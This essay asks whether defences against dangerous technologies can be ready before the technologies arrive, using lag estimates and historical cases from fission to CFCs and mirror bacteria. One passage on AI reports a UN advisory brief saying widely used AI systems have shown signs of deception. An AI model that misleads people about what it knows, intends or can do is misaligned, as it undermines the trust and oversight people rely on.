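# Will defences exist before dangerous technologies do? The argument from the lag between science and engineering

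## What is the argument, and what must be true for it to hold?

The argument from the lag between science and engineering is a reason for optimism about dangerous technologies. Working technologies usually appear years, and often decades, after the scientific discoveries behind them, so people who follow the science have a chance to see a harmful technology coming and build protection before it arrives. If they usually take that chance, disasters from new technology should be rare.

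"Science" in this argument means finding out how some part of the world works, for example that certain heavy atoms can split and release energy. "Engineering" means turning such knowledge into something that works reliably and that somebody can afford to make. A discovery may need only one laboratory and a few people, while the engineering may need scarce materials, factories and many failed attempts. This slower work accounts for most of the science-to-technology lag, the time between a discovery and the first working technology that depends on it. A countermeasure is anything that prevents or limits the harm, such as a vaccine, an air filter, a software patch or a rule that makes suppliers screen their customers. Because scientists tend to publish their discoveries, defenders can often start on a countermeasure before the weapon is finished.

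Suppose a family reads in a planning notice that a developer intends to build a block of flats next door, with windows overlooking their garden. Building will take three years, and in that time the family can grow a hedge. The notice stands for the science, the flats for the engineering and the hedge for the countermeasure. The new neighbours will still have a view of the garden for some years if the hedge needs six years to reach the right height, if the family sees the notice only when the roof is going on, or if nobody gets round to planting.

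### The four premises

The optimistic conclusion follows for a given threat only if four things are true of it:

1. The harmful technology trails the science by a useful margin.
2. People able to act recognise the danger early in that margin.
3. A countermeasure is possible, and its makers can develop it and put it in place in the time that remains.
4. Somebody in fact does the work.

The margin exists only if the engineering is hard, and it may not be. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sands. Fire is practically unknown there, and the inhabitants would think a planet-wide blaze absurd until they had learned a good deal of chemistry. Starting one would then be trivial, so catastrophe would come almost as soon as they understood it was possible. Nielsen was commenting on a paper in which the philosopher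 Nick Bostrom asked what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make.

Recognition of a danger counts only when it reaches people who can act on it. In June 1945 seven scientists of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, wrote a secret memorandum to their government, *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They described themselves as a small group who had known for five years of a grave danger while the rest of mankind was unaware of it. The city planners and civil defence officials who would have had to prepare had not yet been warned.

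The same memorandum bears on whether a countermeasure is possible at all. Franck and colleagues wrote that science had often provided adequate protection against the weapons it made possible, but that no such protection could be promised against nuclear attack. They wrote that protection would have to come from the political organisation of the world. A treaty also counts as a countermeasure under the definition above, but engineers cannot produce one by working harder.

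People may also start the work too late. The Pugwash Conferences, at which scientists discuss arms control, began in 1957. Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, judged in his essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) that this was roughly 15 years too late.

The argument needs all four premises, so it is less likely to hold than any one of them. For example, someone who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, independently of the others, should give the four together about 41 per cent. The true figure may be higher, since early recognition of a threat makes it more likely that somebody does the defensive work. A general claim that technological disasters are unlikely is harder to support, because it covers many threats. If, say, each of ten threats independently has a 95 per cent chance of being matched by a defence in time, the chance that all ten are is about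 60 per cent.

### The timing condition

Warning time runs from the day when people able to act recognise a danger to the day when the harmful use becomes possible. Response time has two parts. Development ends with a countermeasure that works; fielding covers making it, distributing it and installing it at the scale that protection requires. A defence is ready in advance when

development time + fielding time ≤ warning time.

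This supposes that work starts on the day of recognition. Any delay for argument or fundraising belongs on the left-hand side as well.

In a hypothetical case, scientists make a discovery in year 0, people able to act see the danger in year 5, and the resulting weapon becomes possible in year 20. The science-to-technology lag is 20 years, but the warning time is only 15. Starting in year 5, engineers need 8 years to develop a countermeasure and 10 more to field it, so the defence is complete in year 23, three years late. Development alone would finish seven years before the weapon becomes possible, so a defence that exists only in a laboratory can be falsely reassuring. The three-year gap would close if people recognised the danger in year 2, if development or installation took three years less, or if the weapon were delayed until year 23.

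Either of two changes to the story alters the result a good deal. A government could spend heavily on a crash programme to finish the weapon early, in year 7. Or the defenders could have a general-purpose defence, which works against a whole class of threats and so needs no development when a particular threat appears.

| Case | Warning time | Development + fielding | Defence complete | Weapon possible | Outcome |
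|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 15 years | 8 + 10 years | year 23 | year 20 | 3 years late |
| Crash programme | 2 years | 8 + 10 years | year 23 | year 7 | 16 years late |
| General-purpose defence | 15 years | 0 + 10 years | year 15 | year 20 | 5 years early |
| Both | 2 years | 0 + 10 years | year 15 | year 7 | 8 years late |

Even an instantly available design fails against the crash programme, because installing it takes five times as long as the warning lasts. But a general-purpose defence has another advantage that the table leaves out. Its builders can start before anyone recognises the particular threat, and even before the discovery. If they start installing it three years before year 0, they finish in year 7, just in time.

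The condition treats a defence as either complete or absent, but a real defence can be partly in place. In the original case, fielding begins in year 13, so about seven-tenths of the work is done by year 20 if it goes at an even pace. Installing seven-tenths of a country's air filters would prevent a lot of illness, but seven-tenths of a defence against some weapons would be worth very little. *The Absolute Weapon* (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, 1946), an early study of nuclear strategy from Yale, illustrates this with the V-1, the German flying bomb. On 28 August 1944, the best day of London's defence, 101 V-1s approached England and the defenders shot down 97. Had the other four carried atomic bombs, shooting down 97 would not have been enough to protect London.

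A defence can also be ready on time but designed for the wrong weapon. Brodie and colleagues recalled that after the First World War, the British believed underwater sound detection and depth charges were the complete answer to the German submarine. In the Second World War, a slightly improved submarine sank more than 23 million gross tons of shipping. So the countermeasure has to suit the threat that arrives, but defenders working years ahead can only guess what that threat will be.

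Franck and colleagues, scientists on the Manhattan Project, had in effect applied the timing condition. They estimated that, once the bomb was public, other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw level. The only physical countermeasure they could see was to scatter industry and population until no 500-square-mile area of the country was worth attacking. They warned that the United States might have only until rivals drew level to do this. When the Soviet Union exploded its first bomb in 1949, at the early end of their estimate, no such dispersal had taken place.

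### Defence beforehand and response afterwards

A defence that is ready beforehand can prevent or weaken the first attack, whereas a response that starts afterwards can only limit the harm that follows. If nobody in the invented case had begun work on the countermeasure until an attack in year 20, it would have been complete in year 38, leaving people exposed for 18 years instead of three. If the threat copies itself, as a virus does, the harm may also multiply during that time.

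Responses after the fact are still very valuable, and many familiar successes are of this type. Shipbuilders eventually fitted iron armour against the naval shell gun of 1837, and they had the gun itself to work from. In such cases, enough survived the early losses for somebody to learn from them. An unrecoverable disaster, such as human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation, removes that possibility. Joy had this in mind when he warned that people who come to the right course only after trying every other may have lost the chance to take it.

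*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) shows how much the distinction matters. It uses an economic model to weigh the benefits of faster science against the danger of engineered pandemics, and finds that the benefits are greater as long as the new dangers add less than roughly 0.15 per cent a year to mortality and carry no risk of ending civilisation. The forecasts Clancy considers best are well below that level. The case for faster science becomes much less clear when he adds the possibility of a civilisation-ending catastrophe, partly because the forecasters disagree so widely. By his estimate, subject specialists put the annual risk of extinction 140 times higher than "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting near-term events, did. Even if defences will arrive in time to contain ordinary disasters, the question of the worst ones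 therefore remains open.

### Where the argument comes from

The argument appears to have no single originator. Its hopeful half was fairly common among American leaders in autumn 1945. Admiral Chester Nimitz told a Washington audience on 5 October that there had never yet been a weapon against which man could not devise a defence. President Truman told Congress on 23 October that every new weapon would eventually bring some counter-defence (Truman Library, 1945). In November, Scientific American reported that General H. H. Arnold expected the same and extended the claim to the atomic bomb.

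All three men were describing defences that eventually follow weapons, sometimes long afterwards. Even a perfect record of this would show only that people are good at responding once a weapon exists. The argument from the lag adds the bolder claim that the defence can come first. The record was not perfect either. Brodie and colleagues called the doctrine historically inaccurate and observed that after five centuries of firearms nobody had found an adequate answer to the bullet. They complained that people had become used to calling a defence satisfactory when it merely reduced a weapon's effect. The optimism did have some basis in recent experience. In *Implications for Military Policy*, his own essay in the Yale volume, Brodie (1946) allowed that before the atomic bomb one could imagine air defence keeping pace with the bomber.

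Ten years later, a mathematician who had contributed to the work at Los Alamos raised the opposite worry, that defences might come too late. In *Can we survive technology?*, von Neumann (1955) wrote that even minor inventions in nuclear weaponry might prove "decisive in less time than would be required to devise specific countermeasures". He blamed the loss of what he called a safety factor. Since the eighteenth century, industrial societies had absorbed the strains of new technology by spreading over more territory and joining into larger political units, but now they were running out of room. In lines that the Institute for Advanced Study reprinted as *Of Historical Note*, he asked whether people could make the necessary adjustments fast enough, and said it was unreasonable to demand a complete recipe in advance.

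Joy extended the worry to genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology, the building of devices from individual molecules. He argued that these technologies could copy themselves, would need no large facilities or rare materials, and were "too powerful to be shielded against in the time frame of interest". He also doubted that the lag between science and engineering would leave time to prepare. The atomic bomb had required a large and hard final step, but a breakthrough to uncontrolled self-copying might come suddenly. He proposed relinquishment, meaning that societies should give up the most dangerous lines of research. Joy also thought a breakthrough to molecular "assemblers", machines that could build almost anything, was quite likely within 20 years. More than 25 years later nobody has built one, which gives some support to the argument from the lag.

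The law professor Glenn Reynolds had a similar fear but favoured the opposite policy, faster research. In a column quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Reynolds advocates faster nano/AI R&D for safety reasons*, he argued that destructive technologies tend to arrive before protective ones, and that slow progress prolongs the resulting window of vulnerability. Clancy describes the contrary danger, that a grant which speeds up science may give terrorists a new capability before the defence against it exists.

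In the invented case, if every stage ran twice as fast, the defence would be a year and a half late instead of three years, as Reynolds would expect. But von Neumann pointed out that human habits and reaction times fix the pace of most processes, and fielding a defence depends heavily on both. If discovery, recognition and development all took half as long but installation still took ten years, the weapon would become possible in year 10 and the defence would be complete halfway through year 16, six and a half years late.

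## How long does it take to turn a discovery into a working technology?

Economists who have measured the lag between science and technology put it at roughly 20 years on average, but some lags are much shorter. The atomic bomb followed the discovery of nuclear fission by only six and a half years, and doctors were using X-rays within three months of their discovery. The first premise would be fairly safe if every technology took about 20 years, because people can build a lot of protection in that time.

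### Two ways to measure the lag

Clancy estimated this lag for his economic model by comparing research spending with the later productivity of related industries, and by using the scientific papers that patents cite. He reads both kinds of evidence as suggesting that a basic discovery takes about 20 years to affect technology in a rich country such as the United States.

*Fundamental Stocks of Knowledge and Productivity Growth* (Adams, 1990) is an early example of the productivity method. Adams measured how much academic science had accumulated and tested how well it explained productivity in manufacturing industries. If, for example, productivity in the chemical industry matches chemistry research from about 20 years earlier better than research from five or 40 years earlier, then 20 years is the best estimate of the lag. Adams found a lag of about 20 years between the appearance of research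 in universities and its effect on the industries that used it. The lag was about 10 years for academic technology, which is closer to practice, and about 30 years for science that reached an industry through other industries.

Adams also observed that these times are far longer than the development periods found in studies of industrial research. This suggests that for much of the 20 years nobody is engineering anything, because nobody has yet noticed a use for the discovery or decided to pay for it. The argument from the lag relies on engineering being slow, but if a large part of the delay is neglect, a government looking for a weapon can skip that part.

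The productivity method gives only a rough answer. An industry's productivity rises after many firms have adopted a technology, which is usually some years after the first working version appeared. Researchers also tend to have only one short series of annual figures, and have to assume in advance how long the effect of research lasts and how it rises and falls over that time. *Research Lags Revisited*, a study of American agriculture, warns that many researchers underestimate the lag, and that research keeps affecting production long after its effects begin. Clancy adds that Adams used old data and outdated statistical methods. By Adams's estimates, science accounted for between 57 and 136 per cent of productivity growth in manufacturing from 1953 to 1966. Estimates this imprecise are a reason not to rely heavily on the exact figure of 20 years.

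Researchers can use patents to measure the lag between the publication of the papers a patent cites and the date of the patent. *Tracing the Linkages Between Scientific Research and Energy Innovations* combined patent applications with records of scientific publications, and found that the average lag for clean-energy patents had risen from about five years to about eight since the 1980s. This is much shorter than 20 years, probably for two reasons. An inventor may cite a recent paper that rests on a discovery made decades before. And a patent marks something like a prototype, whereas productivity changes only when an industry is using the finished product. Citations are also an imperfect record of which research inventors relied on, since their main purpose is to settle what a patent covers. Many inventors who used scientific research cite no papers, and some of the papers that others cite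 contributed nothing to the invention.

The choice of starting date can change the answer by decades. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) argues that people confuse several different time scales, and so badly mispredict when a technology will be able to do something. The first is the 10 to 20 years that a research idea usually needs to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. Some ideas need much longer, and Brooks gives neural networks, the basis of modern AI, as an example. Scientists published the first computational model of neurons in 1943, and a form close to today's became established in 1960. Neural networks overtook older methods of labelling images in 2012, 69 years after the first model and 52 years after the 1960 version. Somebody who began watching only in 2012 had about a decade before large language models arrived.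 Brooks also describes a "gold rush" after the first solid demonstration, with major improvements about every six months, so decades of slow progress are a poor guide to how fast the last few years will go.

The averages also leave out technologies that owe little to recent science. Clancy reports that about 26 per cent of patents in 2018 directly cited a scientific article. Including patents linked to science only through other patents raises the share to about 61 per cent, though that figure covers patents from 1975 to 2015. In *The Shock of the Old*, the historian Edgerton (2008) also challenges the common picture in which academic science produces the inventions that shape the world. This limits the argument from the lag, since defenders get no warning from a scientific discovery when an attacker combines familiar tools in a new way. For example, the hijackers of September 2001 used airliners,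 which had been in service for decades.

All of these estimates come from a period when people did nearly all research themselves, and AI may now be shortening the lag.

### From the first working version to wide use

The diffusion lag, the time from a technology's first working version to its wide use, is usually longer than the time from discovery to that first version. According to Clancy, the economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri (2014) found that the diffusion lag averaged 44 years across countries and technologies. They also found that new technologies now reach other countries sooner than they used to, but may take longer to spread within them.

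Clancy was not sure that their selection of technologies was representative, so he made his own estimate from health and income. World life expectancy in 1970 was 56.1 years, a level that the United States and Britain had reached in 1920, so the world was 50 years behind. He repeated this comparison for several dates and countries and found an average lag of about 48 years. For income, he estimated that the world average would take about 60 years to catch up with the United States, Germany and Britain if it kept growing at 2.2 per cent a year. He chose 54 years as a compromise and added the 20 years between science and technology, for a total of 74 years before research benefits the average person. Health and income depend on schools and governments as well as technology, so 54 years is also a rough figure.

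Brooks's other three time scales concern what happens outside the laboratory. The second is hype, which can go from almost nothing to daily coverage in the business press within months. The third is deployment at scale, which typically takes 20 years or more for software and longer for machines. Microsoft, for instance, adopted the free operating system Linux in 2012, 21 years after its development began. In 1987 Brooks attended a talk about a self-driving car that had run on a motorway outside Munich. Nearly 40 years later, the leading American operator of such cars has a licence for only about 4,000 of them in San Francisco. The fourth is reshaping the world economy, which he says has always taken more than 50 years of continuous deployment. Brooks is generalising from long experience and from cases he chose himself, which is weaker evidence than a systematic count, but his figures are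 broadly in line with those of Comin and Mestieri.

These decades do not add to the warning time, because a weapon can do harm as soon as one group has a working copy. Most defences have to spread before they work well; a vaccine, for example, protects few people until a large part of the population has had it. The diffusion lag is therefore a better guide to how long it takes to field a defence than to how long an attack will be delayed. If a defence against a new weapon took the average 44 years to come into wide use, even a science-to-technology lag of 20 years would give far too little warning. Governments can field things faster than markets do, but to finish within those 20 years they would have to be more than twice as fast.

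### How long do inventions wait once they are possible?

An invention may be late because a necessary part does not yet exist, or because nobody has had the idea. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026), a post by the economist Alex Tabarrok, describes how Brian Potter, who writes about the history of industry and construction, tried to separate the two causes. He used the AI model Claude to assess whether each of a wide range of inventions could have appeared earlier, and found that most could not. The aeroplane needed an engine that was powerful for its weight. Such engines arrived around 1880, which makes the late 1880s the earliest feasible date for powered flight. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, about 15 years later.

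Potter has published his prompt and the model's output for each invention, so historians can check them. Such checks are worthwhile because language models can produce convincing errors about history, and an "earliest feasible date" depends on judgements about what people could have built but did not. Jason Crawford has asked why the bicycle and the threshing machine came so late. In Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took "so long"?*, he says that such questions are interesting only if the wait was abnormally long, and it takes a broad survey like Potter's to show what is normal.

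Marginal Revolution calls it reassuring that most useful technologies appear quite quickly once they are possible. The same finding is rather worrying for harmful technologies, because it implies that people rarely leave a feasible invention unbuilt for long. Most of the warning therefore has to come before the last missing part is available. In the 1870s, for example, anyone who wanted early warning of the aeroplane would have had to follow the progress of engines.

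Some inventions waited a long time. Potter's list of those furthest behind their time includes the stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete, with canning and the Jacquard loom (which wove patterns automatically) slightly lower. The chemist Humphry Davy suggested in 1800 that nitrous oxide might be useful in surgery, but surgeons went on operating on conscious patients until the 1840s. Two of these five inventions are medical, which is too few to show a pattern. But anaesthesia shows that people can leave a very valuable form of protection undeveloped for decades without any technical obstacle. The argument's fourth premise, that somebody actually does the work, can therefore fail even when the work is technically possible.

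### Fission: from discovery to bomb

In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, chemists in Berlin, found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. This was strange, because a barium atom is little more than half as heavy as a uranium atom. Over Christmas the physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split, and in January Frisch confirmed it by experiment. By the spring of 1939, teams in Paris and New York had shown that a splitting nucleus releases neutrons, which could split other nuclei. A chain reaction, which Leo Szilard had imagined some years before, now looked possible.

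Funding came slowly. Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt of the danger in August 1939, but the American government's first grant for the work was 6,000 dollars. In March 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need far less material than physicists had supposed, so an aircraft might be able to carry one. The British government set up a committee to investigate, and its favourable report in the summer of 1941 helped persuade Roosevelt to expand the American programme that October.

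The United States Army took charge in the summer of 1942. That December, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first self-sustaining chain reaction. Large plants in Tennessee and Washington State then produced the material for the bombs, while scientists at Los Alamos in New Mexico designed the weapons. They tested the first one on 16 July 1945.

The programme cost about two billion dollars in the money of the time and employed roughly 125,000 people at its peak. Most of the money went into the plants. Nobody knew which method of producing the material would work best, so the Americans built plants for several methods at once instead of trying one after another. This was very wasteful by ordinary standards, but it saved years, so the engineering, though difficult, took about three years from the Army's arrival to the test. More than half of the six and a half years had passed before the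 Army arrived, mostly in small-scale research and in persuading governments to act. If governments had decided earlier, the lag might well have been shorter still.

Other countries began from the same published discovery and took much longer:

| Country | First nuclear test | Years since December 1938 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | 6.6 |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | 10.7 |
| Britain | October 1952 | 13.8 |
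| France | February 1960 | 21.2 |
| China | October 1964 | 25.8 |

The average for the five is nearly 16 years, close to the 20-year rule of thumb. But the fastest programme determined how much time the people of Hiroshima had. The later dates partly reflect when each government chose to start, and people working on the later programmes had the advantage of knowing that a bomb could work. Peaceful use of fission also took longer than the first bomb. The first nuclear power station to supply an electricity grid, at Obninsk near Moscow, started supplying it in June 1954, fifteen and a half years after the discovery.

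A defender of the 20-year figure could reply that we should count from an earlier discovery. Henri Becquerel discovered radioactivity in 1896, 49 years before the test, and James Chadwick discovered the neutron in 1932, 13 years before it. A historian could reasonably choose either date, but somebody planning a defence needs to count from when people could first see how a weapon might be built. That was no earlier than the end of 1938, because until then nobody knew of a reaction that could make a bomb work.

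### When the equipment already exists

Wilhelm Röntgen noticed X-rays on 8 November 1895 and announced them at the end of December. By February 1896 doctors were using them to examine broken bones and to look for needles lodged in patients' hands. They could move so quickly because physics laboratories already had the vacuum tubes, electrical coils and photographic plates needed for an X-ray picture. The discovery left almost no engineering to do, which makes X-rays a mild real-life counterpart of Nielsen's planet with the magnesium sands.

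Protection against X-rays came much more slowly. Some users suffered burns and hair loss within the first year, but radiologists did not agree on the first international recommendations for protection until 1928. In terms of the timing condition, the warning time was close to zero and the response took about three decades. The harm was limited because X-rays mainly injured the people who worked with them, and the exposure ended when those people switched the machine off.

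A more recent example is the gene-editing tool CRISPR. In June 2012 researchers reported that they could direct a bacterial protein to cut DNA at a chosen place. By January 2013, about seven months later, other teams had used the technique to edit human cells. The first medical treatment based on it won approval in Britain in November 2023, more than 11 years after the discovery. Much of the extra time went on developing the treatment and on trials to show that it was safe and effective. Somebody who intends harm doesn't need a medicines regulator's approval, so judging by beneficial products can lead us to overestimate the lag for harmful ones.

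Fission and X-rays suggest that it is more useful to ask what a particular discovery still needs before it can do harm than how long technologies take on average. If it needs whole new industries, as fission did, defenders will probably have some years to prepare, and they may be able to see the factories being built. If ordinary laboratories already have the equipment, defenders may have only weeks.

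### Why the average misleads

Lags cannot be shorter than zero but can run to a century, so a few very slow technologies pull the average up. Suppose ten harmful technologies had lags of 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 15, 23, 40 and 80 years. The average is 20 years, but seven of the ten would arrive sooner than that. A defence that took 12 years would come too late for five of them, even if work on each defence began on the day of the discovery. Defenders who planned around the average would be ready for the slow technologies but not for the fast ones, where they most needed help.

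Weapons are also an unrepresentative sample of technologies, because governments at war will pay a great deal for speed. Adams concluded that when real interest rates rise, basic research shrinks relative to development, because a result 20 years away becomes less valuable today. War has a similar effect, since a weapon that arrives after defeat is useless. During the Second World War, many physicists left basic research to work on radar and the bomb. The civilian average therefore probably overstates the lag for weapons that a powerful state badly wants. It may be a better guide to technologies that no state is interested in, since a small group of terrorists could not have paid for the plants in Tennessee.

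Finally, secrecy can hide how much of the lag has already passed. Governments may keep weapons patents secret, so a study of published patents will miss some of the fastest military work. They may also keep outsiders from learning that the engineering has begun. In a passage that Clancy quotes, von Neumann thought that attempts to separate secret science from open science succeed for "perhaps half a decade". He meant this as a reason not to rely on secrecy, but half a decade is most of the time that passed between the discovery of fission and the bomb.

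American physicists began withholding papers on fission in 1940. Two years later Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, looked through American journals and noticed that the subject had disappeared from them. His own research on fission allowed him to infer that the Americans were working on a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin urging that the Soviet Union build one too.

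## Is the danger understood before the technology is built?

Flyorov could see what a secret fission programme meant because the physics that explained how a bomb might work also explained what it would do to a city. Usually the two are separate, and people can know how to build something without knowing how it does harm. Defenders can't prepare for a harm they don't know about, so the second premise holds only if somebody works out the harm before engineers have built the technology. In many well-known cases nobody did, although biologists seem to have done so for mirror bacteria, which do not yet exist.

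### When building comes first

By 1712 Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of an English coal mine. Sadi Carnot published the first general theory of how engines turn heat into work in 1824, and physicists settled the main laws of thermodynamics around 1850. The engineering came more than a century before the science, so nobody could have used the science to foresee the engine's dangers before building it.

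People were also slow to learn how steam engines did harm. Around 1800 engineers began to use steam at high pressure, and boilers began to explode. Some engineers blamed a gas they thought formed inside overheated boilers. In the 1830s the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, tested such theories with American government funding and found several of them false. Congress did not pass an effective inspection law for steamboats until 1852. Societies could survive learning this way because each explosion hurt only the people nearby.

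The makers of present AI systems are in a similar position. They train a neural network on large amounts of data instead of writing its rules, so they understand the training procedure much better than the workings of the finished system. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that outsiders are often alarmed to learn that developers do not understand how their own creations work. In March 2026, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board wrote in a brief that widely used AI systems had already shown signs of deception, meaning behaviour that misleads people about what a system knows, intends or can do. Researchers can now trace some of what happens inside these networks, but they still learn a lot about how the systems behave by watching them after they are built.

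### Harm that appears after decades of use

Thomas Midgley and his colleagues at General Motors developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as safer refrigerants in the late 1920s, and CFCs were in use from about 1930. Older refrigerators contained poisonous gases such as sulphur dioxide, and leaks had killed people. CFCs do not burn, are not very poisonous and hardly react with anything.

Their stability also lets them last long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them up and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom destroys an ozone molecule and then returns to its original state in a second reaction, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone shields the ground from ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer and damages crops.

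Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published this mechanism in 1974, about 44 years after CFCs came into use. Even a more careful manufacturer could hardly have found it in 1930, because Sydney Chapman published the first chemical theory of the ozone layer only that year, and nobody measured CFCs in the open air until James Lovelock did in the early 1970s. Midgley's team could test whether the gas was poisonous or flammable, and it passed both tests.

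Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limits CFCs, in 1987, though some had acted sooner. The United States, for example, banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. But nobody had predicted the worst effect of CFCs, a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. British scientists reported it in 1985, eleven years after scientists had understood the basic mechanism. The hole depended on reactions on the surface of icy clouds, which Molina and Rowland had not considered.

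The treaty has worked well, and a 2022 United Nations assessment expected Antarctic ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2066. But the treaty came after the damage had begun, and its success depended partly on luck. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out in his Nobel lecture that industry might have chosen similar compounds of bromine, which destroys ozone much more efficiently than chlorine. He thought a catastrophic hole would then have opened everywhere and in every season during the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to explain it.

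Physicists understood the blast of a nuclear weapon before they built one, but they were wrong about some other effects and missed at least one for decades. On 1 March 1954, almost nine years after the first nuclear test, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll. Its designers, some of the best physicists in the world, expected an explosion of about six megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one ingredient would take almost no part in the reaction. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat and the inhabited atoll of Rongelap, which the Navy took about two days to evacuate. One of the boat's crew died that September.

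Nobody studied nuclear winter seriously until the 1980s. In 1982 Crutzen and John Birks calculated that smoke from the fires of a nuclear war could block much of the sunlight. A year later Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues estimated with a climate model that inland temperatures could fall far below freezing even in summer. By then the United States and the Soviet Union together had roughly 60,000 warheads. Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider found a milder cooling in 1986, and scientists still disagree about how much smoke would rise high enough to stay in the air for years. If the more pessimistic are right, both governments had spent decades preparing for a war that would have ruined harvests and starved their own people. Scattering cities, as Franck and colleagues proposed in 1945, would not have prevented this.

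### When the experiment may be the disaster

The designers of Castle Bravo could correct their mistake before the next test, but after a mistake in some experiments there might be nobody alive to correct it. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether the heat of an atomic explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough heat to spread the reaction around the world. His colleague Hans Bethe soon concluded that this was practically impossible.

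The calculation compares the rate at which fusing nitrogen would release energy with the rate at which the hot gas would lose it, mostly by radiation. The reaction can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller found that the loss was greater across the temperatures they considered, even when they chose their assumptions to favour ignition. They nevertheless recommended further work, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. Their written report is dated August 1946, a year after the Trinity test, the first explosion of an atomic bomb.

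They were right about the air, but it is harder to say how confident they were entitled to be. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argued in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) that when a calculation gives a tiny probability of disaster, most of the remaining danger comes from the chance that the calculation is wrong. Suppose physicists calculate a risk of one in a billion, but one such calculation in a thousand contains a serious error, and where there is an error the true risk is one in a hundred. The overall risk is then about

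0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001,

or one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the calculated figure. Castle Bravo suggests that an error rate of one in a thousand may be generous. In such a case a second team that checks the work independently does much more good than another decimal place.

### Warnings and what people do with them

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently fled Germany, read about the speech in The Times. By his own account, it irritated him, and he was still thinking about it at a traffic light in London when it occurred to him that if some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the reaction could multiply by itself. He applied for a patent in 1934 and later assigned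 it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

Rutherford had good reasons, since physicists then put far more energy into splitting atoms than they got out. Szilard did not know which element would work, or whether any would. Later in 1934 the chemist Ida Noddack suggested that uranium nuclei might have broken into large pieces in Enrico Fermi's earlier experiments. Other scientists took little notice, and more than four years passed before Hahn and Strassmann's result proved her right.

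Szilard's idea came nearly 12 years before the atomic bomb, but few people could have acted on the warning in 1933, when the leading authority on the subject was saying there was no danger. Governments that wait until the experts agree may lose the most useful years, but acting on every alarm from a clever outsider would waste a great deal of money, because most such alarms come to nothing.

David Collingridge described a more general version of this problem, now known as Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily, but they do not know enough about its effects to say what to change. By the time the harm is obvious, factories, jobs and habits depend on the technology, so changing it is slow and expensive. CFCs are a good example. A manufacturer could have dropped them at little cost in 1930, but had no reason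 to. By the time there was a reason, in 1974, industry was making roughly 800,000 tonnes a year of the two main types. Collingridge thought that people should stop relying on forecasts and prefer technologies that are easy to alter or abandon. Anyone who accepts the argument from the lag has to be more optimistic than he was about how much people can find out early.

Even when people discover a danger early, they may do nothing. The European Environment Agency collected examples in *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in two volumes in 2001 and 2013. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British government factory inspector, warned in an official report that asbestos dust was injuring workers. The government had her warning for 33 years before it made its first rules on asbestos dust in 1931, and Britain banned the last common type of asbestos only in 1999. Doctors in France linked benzene to leukaemia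 in 1928, but American regulators did not reduce the workplace limit to one part per million until 1987.

The Agency was looking for cases where lessons came late, so these cases cannot show how often warnings go unheeded. Its second volume addresses the opposite worry, that regulators often act on false alarms. Its contributors examined 88 supposed false alarms and judged that only four really were false. That count depends on how strictly they defined a false alarm, but it gives little support to the worry.

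### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. In a mirror bacterium, all of these molecules would be reversed. Existing life could not evolve into a mirror bacterium, because everything would have to reverse at once, so one could come only from a laboratory.

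In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in the journal *Science* that nobody should make such organisms (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, and a reversed shape fits poorly, like a left glove on a right hand. Mirror bacteria might therefore cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. The viruses and predators that control ordinary bacteria would mostly fail against them too, so the bacteria might spread through soil and water like an invasive species. The scientists called their analysis uncertain but said they could not rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species.

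They could reach this view without a mirror bacterium to study. Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, explain that chemists have made mirror-image molecules for decades and have tested how immune systems and enzymes react to them. Cooper and Sweere also describe two inborn immune defects that cause severe infections from early life and kill 40 per cent or more of patients despite aggressive treatment. Each defect probably disables less of the immune system than mirror bacteria would evade. CFCs, by contrast, were easy to make, but nobody could understand their harm until chemists had learned how the stratosphere works. Mirror bacteria are hard to build, but their danger is much easier to foresee because most of the relevant biology is already known.

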